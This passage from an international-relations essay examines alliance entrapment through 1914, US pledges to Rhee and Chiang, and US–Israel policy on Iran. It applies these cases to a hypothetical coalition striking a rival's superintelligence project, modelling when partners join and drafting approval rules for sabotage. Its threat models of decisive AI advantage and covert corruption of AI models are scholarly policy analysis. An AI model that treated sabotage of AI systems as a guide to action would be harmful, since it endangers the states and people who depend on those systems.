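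They also reject two common explanations for the failure to form an alliance against Hitler. One is that France and the Soviet Union distrusted each other's ideologies, but republican France had allied with the Tsar before 1914. The other is that the Soviet Union had no border with Germany. It gained one in September 1939, when the two countries divided Poland, but Stalin continued to wait.

Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argued that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the outbreak of the First World War. In the version he criticizes, a hawkish state acts recklessly because it knows that its peaceful partner cannot risk losing it, and the partner reluctantly follows. Tierney drew on research about how allies restrain each other and on newer histories of the war's origins.

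Many of those histories describe governments that chose to fight. Hamilton and Herwig, quoted in a 2011 student essay for E-International Relations, concluded that Austria-Hungary's leaders were the first to opt for war, "with plan and foresight". Harrison (2014) calls the idea of an inadvertent war a myth. Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary, often called the blank cheque, went well beyond what their treaty required. In *After Sarajevo*, Zagare uses a game-theoretic model to explain why Germany gave a weaker ally control over part of German foreign policy, and finds an explanation that fits what the leaders of both countries believed at the time. Italy, allied with both countries, stayed neutral in 1914 and joined the other side a year later.

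Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had only tried to explain why the war spread across the continent, not why it began. Tierney's reading is understandable, since their original article does discuss the causes of both wars, but most of its evidence concerns how allies responded once a crisis had started. *Economic Interdependence and the First World War* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2011) also describes a war that began in a part of Europe with few economic ties and reached the more connected powers through their alliances. Historians still disagree about who was to blame after more than a century, which a contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF forum found discouraging.

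The reply is good enough here, because a hawkish member may choose war deliberately and still draw in its partners, who care mainly about being drawn in. But Tierney's challenge weakens 1914 as an example of entrapment. France was the keener of the two in 1912, so it was not a peaceful state dragged into war by a reckless Russia. Glenn Snyder judged in his later book that the great powers of 1914 regarded losing an ally as the worst outcome and war as only the second worst. The case is therefore a better example of fear of abandonment than of reckless allies.

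### If the first superintelligence wins everything

Christensen and Snyder expected nuclear weapons to make both mistakes less likely, because a state with a secure arsenal is hard to conquer whatever happens to its allies. A decisive strategic advantage from AI would remove that protection. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that superintelligence could give such an advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and stopped a nuclear-armed enemy from retaliating.

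Others share Wildeford and Delaney's doubt that this could happen. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even from a superintelligence, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) mentions Coates, who considers a decisive advantage unlikely for technical reasons. But 1914 suggests that a belief can drive policy whether or not it is true, and some leaders already talk as if they believe AI will be decisive. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though they see little sign so far that China is racing to superintelligence.

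The belief matters because it makes waiting look useless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the point by comparing an AI race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike that has a probability π of disarming its enemy. If the strike fails, the state suffers destruction D, and it pays a cost I in either case. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

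(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With D = 100 and I = 5, the prize must be worth about 17 to justify a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success, and 950 to justify one with a 10 per cent chance. Submarines and hidden missiles keep the chance of success (π) low, so both sides can wait. In the model's AI race, the loser ends up with almost nothing and cannot retaliate, and a state does not make a catastrophe less likely by waiting.

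The belief that AI will be decisive is an extreme form of what generals expected in 1914, that the first weeks would settle the war. Christensen and Snyder's theory therefore seems to predict that members of an AI coalition will follow each other into almost any strike. That may not hold for small members. Russia invaded East Prussia because it thought its army could save France. A small member may be just as frightened of the target state's project but have nothing to contribute to stopping it.

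### When a partner should join a strike

A simple rule shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage if nobody stops it, L the partner's loss if it does, and d the amount by which joining raises the chance of stopping it. If the others have a chance s of succeeding without the partner, its expected loss from staying out is p × (1 − s) × L. Joining reduces this to p × (1 − s − d) × L but adds the cost of taking part. The partner should therefore join if

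p × L × d > the extra cost of joining.

The comparison doesn't depend on s, the others' own chance of success, so the partner needs to consider only what difference its own help would make. The following numbers are illustrative, with L = 100 and an extra cost of 5.

| Chance of a decisive advantage (p) | Difference the partner makes (d) | Value of joining (p × L × d) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
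| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | Stay out |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | Join |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.6 | Stay out |

In the first two rows, a partner that makes a moderate difference switches from staying out to joining at p = 0.5 as it becomes more convinced of the danger. The partner in the third row would stay out even if it were certain of the danger, because the value of joining would rise only to 2. Belief in decisive stakes therefore produces chain-ganging only where the partner's help matters.

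The same rule fits both historical cases. Stalin had as much to lose from a German victory as the Tsar had in 1914, but he thought France could manage without him, so he saw little value in joining. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, assumes that world leaders who understand the threat will probably be willing to act against it, with limited military force if necessary. Understanding the threat would raise p and L, but it would not give a country without suitable weapons or bases any more influence over the outcome.

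A very large L can make up for a small d. At p = 0.8 and d = 0.02, a partner would join if it thought the loss more than about 63 times as bad as the extra cost. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence might well think so. But if the target has nuclear weapons, the cost of joining could also include the partner's own destruction, which would shrink the ratio of loss to cost. The extra cost includes only the damage that joining would add, so a state that expects retaliation even if it stays out, as some Gulf states suffered from Iran, has less to lose by joining.

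Partners that control something the strike requires would have the most influence. If the only airfield within range belongs to a host state, its help might raise the chance of success by 0.5. At p = 0.8, the value of joining is then 40, which would justify far greater losses than its partners would accept. The host, which is the most exposed member, therefore has the strongest reason to take part.

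Most other members might contribute little, especially if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that data centres are easy to sabotage, because the hawkish member could then act alone. Christensen and Snyder's distinction between attack and defence therefore has conflicting implications for AI. Partners who believe superintelligence would let its owner defeat everyone have a reason to join a strike, but if they also believe anyone can easily stop the project, they have a reason to leave it to somebody else.

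They might do so even when they would all gain by acting together. Suppose five partners each raise the chance of success by 0.02, for a total of 0.1. With p = 0.8, each would gain 8 from the joint effort and give up 5. But joining adds only 1.6 to a partner's own security, so each would rather let the other four go ahead. A coalition could deal with this by making each member's contribution conditional on the others' contributions, though that would also give every member a veto.

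### Disagreement, punishment and changing sides

The rule treats p as the same for both partners, but they would probably disagree about it. If the hawkish member puts p at 0.8 and its partner puts it at 0.2, the same strike is worth 8 to one and 2 to the other. They could not easily settle this with evidence because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and measurements of its abilities are imprecise. A partner with good spies might also be less afraid, because it could hope to steal the rival's research. Gamelin's two briefings also show that a government that wants to stay out can choose the lower estimate, and one that wants help can exaggerate how much difference the help would make.

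Partners may also disagree about L. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that the winner could use its advantage to shut down every other AI programme by force. A country with its own programme would therefore lose more. A target might try to reduce the expected loss by promising moderation. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses this as a policy for the United States, and suggests that rivals might not start a preventive war if they were more confident that the United States would not trample them. The same promises could divide a coalition if some members believed them and others did not.

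*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and it can be used to see what would change if the loser of the race lost less. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both states. Suppose the two are equally capable and technological uncertainty is low, so that a state racing against a paused rival would usually win. If W is 1, the model's formulas imply that each state will pause, provided the other does, once it thinks losing control of AI would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If W is 0.7, so that the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the threshold falls to 0.8.

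The equivalent change in the rule for joining a strike would cut L from 100 to 70. At p = 0.8 and d = 0.1, the value of joining would fall from 8 to 5.6, only just above the cost. Believing that the winner takes everything thus makes states readier both to attack a rival's project and to start their own. If a coalition's leaders kept repeating that belief, they might gain support for strikes but lose members' compliance with the limits the coalition was enforcing. Roussel and colleagues leave larger groups of states, and states that disagree about the danger, to later work.

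Allies can also change the calculation by punishing a member that stays out. Suppose the hawkish member would respond by cutting off its partner's supply of advanced chips, a loss of 4. The extra loss from joining then falls from 5 to 1. Even at p = 0.2, the benefit of joining is greater than 1, so the partner joins a strike that it thinks the danger does not justify. This is closer to entrapment than anything France did in 1914, though the fear of losing an ally is the same.

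Finally, a partner might try to join the likely winner. If it believes the target state will probably succeed, p is higher, which gives it more reason to stop the target but also more reason to seek good terms from it. If the target offered a deal that reduced the partner's loss from 100 to 40, joining the strike would be worth only 3.2 at p = 0.8 and d = 0.1, and the partner would stay out. Katzke and Futerman quote an account of a war game on AI races which said that states "not allied with the deployer" might see its superintelligence as a threat to their existence. Allying with the deployer is one way to escape that threat.

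But the winner might not keep its promises. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that rivals could agree in advance to share power, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of it is worth more to them than a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no incentive to share, so the agreement would need to be binding from the start. A coalition member that plans to change sides therefore has reason to do it early, while the rival still needs its help and nobody can be sure who will win.

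## American pledges to South Korea and Taiwan, worded to prevent unwanted wars

In the early 1950s the United States took on two allies whose leaders wanted wars it opposed. Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president, hoped to conquer North Korea. Chiang Kai-shek had lost China's civil war, moved his Nationalist government to Taiwan in 1949, and planned to retake the mainland. The United States signed defence treaties to deter communist attacks on both allies, and used side agreements, aid and control of supplies to keep them from starting wars that could draw it in.

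### Rhee and the armistice

By June 1953 the United Nations Command, the American-led force defending South Korea, had nearly agreed on an armistice with North Korea and China that would leave Korea divided. On 18 June about 25,000 North Korean prisoners who did not want to go home escaped from the Command's camps with help from South Korean guards. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes the Command's leader, Mark Clark, as writing that the escape happened "at Rhee's order" (Syngman Rhee was South Korea's president). The two sides had argued for more than a year about returning prisoners, so the escape could have wrecked the talks.

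Rhee could spoil the armistice, and he used that power to bargain for an American pledge. Around 1 July, Rhee (1953) offered to stop obstructing it if the United States promised that, should a later peace conference fail, it would resume fighting "until the unification of Korea is accomplished". American officials had already considered a contingency plan called Everready, which included removing him from power. The State Department's *Communist and UNC Proposals at Panmunjom* records that they chose to offer a security pact instead. Robertson (1953), the American envoy, reported that in July Rhee agreed not to obstruct the armistice so long as it did not harm South Korea's "national survival".

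Robertson also noticed that Rhee's draft treaty copied NATO's wording rather than that of the 1951 American treaty with the Philippines. NATO's members agree to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Under the Philippine treaty, each side recognises only that an attack on the other would endanger its own peace and safety, and declares that it would act "in accordance with its constitutional processes". The Philippines had wanted a firmer promise too, as Leppo recounts in *Crafting Commitment*, a 2025 dissertation on how states word alliances. The treaty that Washington signed with South Korea in October 1953 followed the Philippine model.

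The treaty with South Korea covered only territory that the country already controlled, or that the United States later recognised as lawfully South Korean. When the Senate approved the treaty in January 1954, it added that neither side had to help the other except against an "external armed attack". If Rhee had seized a strip of North Korea and the North had counterattacked there, the United States would not have had to help him. The United States was much firmer about an unprovoked attack. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had promised an "immediate and automatic military reaction", words that Rhee quoted back to him in *The President of the Republic of Korea to the Secretary of State*.

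But a July 1953 cable to the State Department warned that Rhee was seeking American support "precisely in the circumstances" in which South Korea itself broke the armistice.

### What Washington would do if Rhee attacked alone

The National Security Council's *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea*, written that autumn, discusses entrapment unusually frankly. The council's planners thought that joining a South Korean offensive would let Rhee decide "on war or peace for the United States". They thought abandoning him would be almost as bad, because a withdrawal would take at least six months, deprive the West of 600,000 trained South Korean soldiers, and eventually give the communists all of Korea. If American troops stayed in place without helping, enemy aircraft might bomb the supply lines they shared with the South Koreans, and the Americans could be fighting almost immediately.

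Rhee knew how unattractive these choices were. The planners thought he might attack if he saw even "a slight chance" of drawing the Americans in, but not if he was convinced he couldn't involve them. They therefore had to decide on their response in advance and make him believe it. Eisenhower approved the resulting policy on 20 November 1953. As Lay set out in *U.S. Objectives and Courses of Action in Korea*, officials would formally warn Rhee that if he attacked alone, UN forces would not support him, the United States would send no supplies, and all economic aid would stop at once. Commanders would also position their forces to make the warning credible.

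Under this policy, however, the United States would still fight if communist attacks on the South Korean army seriously threatened nearby UN forces. Rhee could therefore draw it into a war by putting those forces in enough danger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected his government to make "every conceivable attempt" to involve UN forces, according to papers that the State Department later published.

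Washington also worried that Rhee would take silence for consent. In the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President*, written before Vice President Richard Nixon visited Seoul in November, Dulles warned Eisenhower that if Nixon was "merely acquiescent", Rhee would think he had secret American support. After the visit, Rhee promised in writing to inform Eisenhower before acting alone, but promised nothing more. In *President Eisenhower to the President of the Republic of Korea*, Eisenhower (1954) replied that Nixon was satisfied that Rhee would not restart the war, and that "in reliance on this" he would ask Congress to ratify the treaty. He also refused to promise to keep the American position secret, which left him free to disown an attack in public.

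Washington next sought to put the limits on Rhee's army into an agreement. In September 1954 the Department of the Army (1954) sent its commander in the region a draft of what became the Agreed Minute. South Korea would keep its forces "under the operational control of the United Nations Command" while the Command was responsible for its defence. In return it would get up to $700 million in aid that fiscal year and support for as many as 720,000 troops. The South Koreans persuaded Washington to delete a promise to support unification "by all peaceful means", though the Americans restated it in a separate note. Washington brought the defence treaty into force only after the two governments initialled the Minute on 17 November. Yungblud and Sadakov (2021), in *Inclusion of the Republic of Korea in the US Defense Perimeter*, conclude that the United States made concessions but gained a counterweight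 to Rhee by controlling his forces.

South Korea never launched its offensive. The National Security Council's *Note by the Executive Secretary*, a later policy paper, claims that South Korean leaders would have reopened the war if American officials had not frequently reminded them that no supplies would come. This is plausible, although those officials had an obvious interest in believing it and Rhee also had reason to fear losing to China. His army could not fight for long without American supplies. An AI coalition may not have such leverage over a member that can sabotage a data centre with its own hackers.

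### A treaty for Beijing and a note for Chiang

China began shelling Quemoy, a Nationalist-held island just off the mainland, in September 1954. Three months later the United States and Taiwan signed a defence treaty. The treaty, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Mutual Defense Treaty with the Republic of China* (1955), was meant to ensure that "no potential aggressor could be under the illusion that either of them stands alone". Article V repeated the Philippine formula. Article VI limited the American pledge to Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, leaving out Quemoy, though both governments could agree to add other territory.

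On 10 December, Dulles and Taiwan's foreign minister, George Yeh, exchanged notes about attacks launched from Nationalist territory. They agreed that "such use of force will be a matter of joint agreement", except for emergency action that was "clearly an exercise of the inherent right of self-defense". Chiang also needed American consent to move jointly equipped forces off Taiwan if this would substantially weaken the island's defences. Glenn Snyder thought no single text could give a state leverage over both its ally and its adversary. Washington avoided this problem by using the treaty to warn Beijing and the notes to restrain Chiang.

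Under the notes, Chiang could not invade the mainland without permission, but he could still place so many soldiers within range of Chinese guns that Washington could hardly ignore them. In January 1955 Congress authorised Eisenhower to protect Taiwan and "related positions", without specifying whether these included Quemoy. By 1958 Chiang had put about a third of his army on the offshore islands, and when China bombarded them again, the US Navy escorted his supply ships. Rapp-Hooper (2015), in *Absolute Alliances*, argues that vague guarantees can draw a protector into crises like this one, because it feels a need to clarify its commitment once a weak ally is in danger.

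Dulles then persuaded Chiang to declare publicly that force would not be his main means of recovering the mainland. When Chiang considered an invasion in 1962, the Kennedy administration refused to support it and told Beijing so. The requirement for joint agreement therefore also helped reassure Beijing.

### Why the United States made separate alliances

The political scientist Victor Cha argues, in a 2010 article and a later book both called *Powerplay*, that fear of allies like Rhee and Chiang explains why the United States built two-party alliances in East Asia instead of an Asian NATO. In a two-party alliance, a superpower can threaten to withhold money, weapons and fuel, and its dependent ally has no other member to turn to. In a larger alliance, Rhee and Chiang might have backed each other's plans and weakened American control.

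The Korean and Taiwanese documents fit Cha's argument well, but they do not show that the United States built its whole Asian alliance system mainly to control its allies. Hemmer and Katzenstein, in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002), argue that American leaders felt they belonged to the same community as Europeans and saw Asian allies less as equals. Washington also joined a multilateral pact for Southeast Asia in September 1954, and the preamble to the Taiwan treaty refers to a future "more comprehensive system of regional security". But the Southeast Asian pact included neither South Korea nor Taiwan, as Cha would expect.

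Adding members to an enforcement coalition would make its sanctions more effective but, if Cha is right, would leave each member with less control over the others. If the hawkish member is also the strongest, nobody has the power over it that Washington had over Rhee.

### Which pledges deter without emboldening?

Brett Benson's *Constructing International Security* (2012) classifies pledges by when they require the protector to fight. The table applies his main distinctions to cases in this history.

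| Pledge | When the protector fights | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Whenever the ally is at war, whoever started it | Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary in July 1914 | The ally starts a war because it expects help |
| Conditional | Only if the adversary started the war | The treaty with South Korea | The ally hides its own part in starting the war |
| Probabilistic | Perhaps, because the protector keeps the choice | American policy on Taiwan since the treaty ended | The ally or the adversary misjudges the chance of help |

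Benson found that, among alliances from 1816 to 2000, pledges to defend an ally only against aggression were associated with less conflict, while some broader pledges were associated with more. A conditional pledge can guarantee help to an ally that is attacked and refuse it to one that starts a war, but this works only if the protector can tell who started the fighting. If it can't, Benson thinks a probabilistic pledge, which leaves the ally unsure of getting help, may be better because the ally then bears more of the risk of its own provocations.

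This evidence is only a correlation, because states choose what to promise according to the wars they expect. Leppo's study of bilateral alliances since the Second World War has the same problem. He found that deeper agreements, which combine precise terms with close military integration, were associated with more conflict. They may embolden allies, or states may sign them because they already expect a war. In his survey experiment, students at the University of Georgia expected more damage to a state's reputation if it broke a precise pledge. A conditional pledge should therefore be precise about when members will not help as well as when they will.

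### Can uncertainty restrain both sides?

Suppose an adversary would gain 40 by attacking if the protector stayed out, and lose 60 if the protector intervened. It will attack if it thinks the chance of intervention is below 40 per cent. Suppose also that the ally would gain 30 by provoking a crisis if the protector helped, and lose 70 if the protector did not. The ally will provoke a crisis if it thinks the chance of help is above 70 per cent. An ambiguous pledge can restrain both if both put the chance of intervention between 40 and 70 per cent.

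That range disappears if the adversary values the prize highly enough. If it would gain 240, the chance of intervention must be above 80 per cent to deter it, which is also high enough to embolden the ally. A target state that thought superintelligence would be decisive might be in this position. A conditional pledge can deter the adversary without emboldening the ally by making help almost certain after an unprovoked attack and very unlikely after one the ally provoked.

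Ambiguity can also fail because the ally and the adversary interpret it differently. If the ally puts the chance of American help at 80 per cent and the adversary puts it at 30, neither is restrained. An ally that thinks help is very unlikely may try to protect itself. South Korea and Taiwan both worked secretly toward nuclear weapons in the 1970s, when they doubted American protection, and Washington pressed them to stop. A member of an AI coalition with similar doubts might build the kind of system the coalition was meant to prevent.

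### The argument over Taiwan in 2026

When the United States recognised Beijing in 1979, it ended its defence treaty with Taiwan by giving the one year's notice that Article X required. The Taiwan Relations Act, passed that year, calls an attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force a matter of "grave concern" and provides for arms sales, but does not promise American troops. Later presidents have usually refused to say whether they would fight. Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in 1996 after China fired missiles near Taiwan, and in 2003 George W. Bush publicly criticised Taiwan's president for seeking to change the island's status unilaterally. Joe Biden said four times that the United States would defend Taiwan, but his officials insisted each time that policy had not changed. In 2025 Donald Trump declined to say whether it would.

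Supporters of a clear pledge argue that ambiguity worked when China was too weak to invade, but now encourages it to risk an attack. Richard Haass and David Sacks proposed in 2020 that Washington announce that it would respond to an attack on Taiwan, while continuing to oppose unilateral changes by either side. In Benson's terms, this is a conditional pledge. Its supporters think it is unlikely to embolden Taiwan, because most Taiwanese tell pollsters they prefer some version of the status quo to immediate independence.

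Defenders of ambiguity reply that China's military already plans for American intervention, so a promise to intervene would add little deterrence. It might also convince Beijing that Washington was restoring the old alliance and closing off peaceful unification. Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen argue that threats deter only if Beijing also believes that restraint will not mean losing Taiwan permanently. Other critics want to reduce the commitment because they don't think Taiwan is worth a war between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race makes war over the island more likely. Both sides of the debate over a promise can cite this warning, since the value of Taiwan's chip factories strengthens the case for deterring an attack and makes provoking one more damaging.

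The conditional pledge works less well because Washington and Beijing disagree on what counts as starting a war. China's 2005 Anti-Secession Law authorises "non-peaceful means" in response to secession, so Beijing could describe an invasion as a reply to Taiwan's provocation. It could also impose a blockade and call it customs enforcement. A promise to fight would be unclear unless Washington said how it would treat such cases.

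### A pledge for an AI coalition

The American treaties mainly covered attacks on an ally, but an enforcement coalition also needs a rule for retaliation after its own members attack. The five states in the earlier hypothetical case might agree to the following:

1. A member that wants to sabotage or attack an AI project in the target state must first get approval from four of the five members, including any whose territory or networks it will use.
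2. If the target retaliates for an approved action, every member will help to defend whichever member it hits.
3. A member that acts without approval has no right to help against the retaliation. Members that took no part keep that right, even if the attacker used their territory.
4. A member may act without approval to stop an armed attack that has already begun. Training an AI system is not an armed attack.
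5. If members disagree about who acted, they will help each other with air and cyber defence until they decide. No member has to strike back during that time.

The rule is fairly easy to apply to the bombing of a data centre, since radar and satellites would probably reveal where the aircraft came from. It is harder to apply to covert sabotage. In 1953 the National Security Council's planners expected whichever side restarted the Korean war to "confuse responsibility", but with troops along the front they thought they could quickly establish the truth. An AI coalition might know only that a training run had failed and that the target blamed a coalition member. Clause 5 would then give the culprit some protection for as long as it denied involvement. Its partners could demand access to its records, but an innocent government might also refuse, to protect other secrets.

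Retaliation can have two causes as well. Suppose the coalition approves an operation to disable a power plant, and the hawkish member also secretly corrupts the target's AI model. The target discovers both and fires missiles at the hawkish member. That member would claim help under clause 2, while its partners would invoke clause 3. They could ask whether the target would have retaliated for the power plant alone, but only the target's leaders would know. A stricter rule would deny help to any member that ran an unapproved operation at the same time, but this would give members another reason to hide such operations.

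The members would also have to decide what counts as sabotage. If the rule covered every intrusion into the target's computers, intelligence agencies would need their partners' approval for ordinary spying. If it covered only physical damage, a member could erase a model worth billions of dollars and claim that it had needed no approval. The members could require approval for altering or deleting data or interrupting a system, but not for copying data. But stealing a model might provoke the target just as much, so they would still need to say whether they would help a member that faced retaliation for the theft. They would also need to apply the same definition to the target's response, or a member could treat its own hacking as espionage and the target's as an attack.

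A frightened government would be most likely to break clause 4. The Taiwan notes required emergency action to be "clearly" self-defence, which was practical when the emergency was an artillery barrage. A member that agreed with Hendrycks and Khoja that a bid for superintelligence can be an act of war would say that the attack had begun when the target started training. If it thought the target was days from success, it would not wait weeks for a vote. The coalition could promise a vote within 24 hours, though members would have less time to check the evidence. It could also let any two members order a temporary, reversible disruption while the others deliberated, but that would weaken the protection against entrapment.

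Even a clear exclusion may fail if the hawkish member doesn't believe it. Rhee's protectors had soldiers beside his army and planned to fight if those soldiers were in serious danger. If partners kept engineers and air-defence crews at the hawkish member's bases, its leaders could expect the partners to fight for them too. Moving those people elsewhere would make the exclusion more credible but weaken the member's defence against an unprovoked attack.

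## How Washington restrained Israel over Iran and then joined it, 2010–2026

Washington had strong leverage over Syngman Rhee because South Korea's army could not have fought for long without American supplies. It had less leverage over Israel, which by 2010 had a modern air force, a capable foreign intelligence service (the Mossad) and nuclear weapons, though it has never admitted having them. Israel had no defence treaty with the United States, so there was no agreed point at which American help would stop.

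The United States and Israel both wanted to keep Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, but they disagreed for years about when to use force. Washington held Israel back in 2012. In June 2025 it could not or would not, and nine days after Israel attacked, American aircraft bombed Iran too. On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked Iran together.

### When one ally can hold back another

In *Warring Friends*, Pressman (2012) argued that a stronger ally usually succeeds in restraining a weaker one if it mobilises its power, by using or threatening to use its money, weapons and diplomatic influence. Stronger allies often don't mobilise their power. Whether they do depends on how united their leaders are, how highly those leaders rank the issue among their security priorities, whether the weaker ally deceives them, and whether some other policy could serve instead.

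American attempts to restrain Israel had a mixed record before the dispute over Iran. In 1991 Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities, hoping to provoke retaliation that would split the Arab states from the American-led coalition. Washington sent air defences, stepped up its hunt for the launchers, and refused to provide the codes that Israeli pilots needed to fly safely among American aircraft. Israel stayed out of the war. In 1982, however, Israeli leaders described a limited operation in Lebanon and then sent the army on to Beirut, while American officials disagreed about how hard to object.

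### Israel's closing window, 2010–2012

In 2009 Barack Obama revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, but it had no bomb that could reach the plant. The United States had both such a bomb and the heavy bombers to carry it. Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, warned in November 2011 that within a year Iran's programme would enter a "zone of immunity", where an Israeli attack could do little to it.

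The United States and Israel had different deadlines for acting against Iran. *Restraining an Ally* (Sobelman 2018) explains that Obama's threshold was an Iranian attempt to build a bomb, while Israel's was the point at which Iran could build one quickly from sites that Israel could no longer destroy. Obama could wait because the United States would still be able to strike later. If Israel waited too, it would have to rely on an American president to act on its behalf, perhaps years later. Barak told Obama that no leader could commit himself to what he would do in a year or two, and that Israel could not be sure "our friend will show up". He also thought that stopping Iran was a vital interest for Israel but only an important one for the United States.

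This was a fear of abandonment, though Israel could be abandoned even if Obama was sincere. A future president might look at an Iranian bomb programme, weigh American interests honestly, and decide against a war. By then Israel would have lost its own military option and, with it, much of its influence over American policy.

American officials feared entrapment. The United States had troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, the world economy was still weak, and Obama faced an election in 2012. Leon Panetta, his defence secretary, warned that Iran would blame the United States for an Israeli attack and might strike American ships and bases. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said many in government would have thought an Israeli raid was meant to put "us at war with Iran".

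Until 2011 Israel had mostly presented Iran as the world's problem. In 2009 Israel's foreign minister suggested that the United States take responsibility for solving it, which came close to buck-passing. But Israel was already preparing an attack. Israeli television later reported that in 2010 Barak and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the armed forces to get ready for a strike, but the military chief and the head of the Mossad resisted.

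In 2011 the two men ordered the military and the Mossad to be able to attack within 15 days. American intelligence detected Israeli aircraft crossing into Iranian airspace, apparently to test its defences, and Washington sent a second aircraft carrier to the region. When Panetta asked for two weeks' warning of an attack, Barak refused to promise even 24 hours and offered only enough notice to protect American soldiers.

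Israel asked for sanctions on Iran's oil exports and central bank, and for a military threat that Iran would believe. The United States asked Israel for warning and, above all, for time. Gary Samore, an adviser to Obama, told Sobelman that stopping an Israeli attack became in some ways a more immediate goal than stopping Iran. Washington used several means to prevent an Israeli attack, one of which dated from George W. Bush's presidency.

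| Means | What Washington did | Why it might not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld weapons | In 2008 it turned down Israeli requests for arms suited to a strike. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, thought that supplying them would signal support and hand Israel the initiative | Israel could still attack with the weapons it had |
| Public distance | General Martin Dempsey, the top American officer, said he did not want to be "complicit". An Israeli newspaper reported that Washington had told Iran it would not back an Israeli attack if Iran left American interests in the Gulf alone | Iran might have felt safer in continuing its programme |
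| Reassurance | Obama said that he did not bluff, and tightened sanctions | Barak privately wondered whether that statement was itself a bluff |
| Intelligence sharing | Panetta showed Barak what a new American bunker-busting bomb could do. The two countries had earlier worked together on a cyberattack against Iran's centrifuges | Israel hid its own plans, so American agencies spied on its air bases |
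| A promise to act later | Obama pledged to prevent Iran from getting a bomb, and ruled out merely containing a nuclear Iran | He could not bind himself or his successors |

American officials also stalled by visiting Israel about every two weeks, reasoning that it could hardly start a war while the vice president or the top general was on his way there.

The dispute became public in September 2012, when Netanyahu urged Obama to set a red line that Iran could not cross without consequences. Obama's officials refused, saying he needed "decision-making room", and Panetta complained that people used red lines to put others in a corner. Netanyahu wanted to put Obama in a corner, because a president who still had a choice might choose not to fight. At the United Nations on 27 September, Netanyahu drew his own line at the point when Iran had enough medium-enriched uranium to begin the final stage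 for a bomb. He said Iran would not reach it until the following spring or summer, and the threat of an attack before the American election disappeared. By then, Barak had privately told a confidant of Obama's that he no longer favoured a strike.

Washington avoided both a war and a binding promise to start one. Israel got sanctions that Obama had been holding back. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, estimated that they might otherwise have taken another year or so. Iran's crude oil exports fell by 60 per cent from their pre-2011 level. American diplomats used the danger of an Israeli attack to persuade China, India and others to cut their purchases. But the war scare also made the White House keener on talks with Iran, and these led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, which Netanyahu called a historic mistake.

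It remains unclear whether Israel would have attacked. Tamir Pardo, who ran the Mossad at the time, thought that if the threat was a bluff, at most two people knew. Barak later said that the preparations were real, "which doesn't necessarily mean that we would have done it". This uncertainty weakens 2012 as evidence for Pressman's theory, because if Israel was bluffing, it would have stopped anyway. But the case fits his conditions. The administration was largely united, avoiding a war was among its top goals, and it could offer sanctions as an alternative. It also had help inside Israel, where the security chiefs opposed acting alone and some talked to their American counterparts every day.

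### Disagreement over what Iran was doing

Much of the quarrel arose because the two governments read similar evidence with different questions in mind. In the National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, the American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. They were less sure that Iran had not restarted it, and thought Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing weapons. Barak replied that Iran had probably resumed the work. The finding was alarming for Israel whether or not it was right. George W. Bush later wrote that it had tied his hands, since he could hardly bomb a country for a weapons programme that his own agencies said was inactive.

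In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Donald Trump's director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one. She added that its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without such weapons. But when Israel attacked in June, Netanyahu said that Iran had enough uranium for nine bombs, had begun to turn it into weapons, and could have a bomb within months or a year. Asked about Gabbard's testimony a few days after the attack, Trump said he didn't care what she had said.

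These statements conflict less than they seem to. Gabbard said that Khamenei had not decided to build nuclear weapons, and Netanyahu's figure of nine bombs was the number Iran could make if he did. Inspectors found roughly as much uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, as Netanyahu claimed. The statements do conflict over whether Iran had begun making weapons, and Israel did not publish enough evidence to settle that question.

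The claims of early 2026 are harder to defend. Trump had said for eight months that the American strikes of 2025 had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites. In February 2026 he told Congress that Iran had restarted its programme and was developing missiles that could reach the United States, although American intelligence did not expect such missiles before 2035. International inspectors had found no evidence that Iran was making a bomb, but they could not verify what had happened to the uranium because Iran had kept them out of the damaged sites. *How Trump decided to go to war* (Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the administration's claims about an imminent threat as false.

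### June 2025

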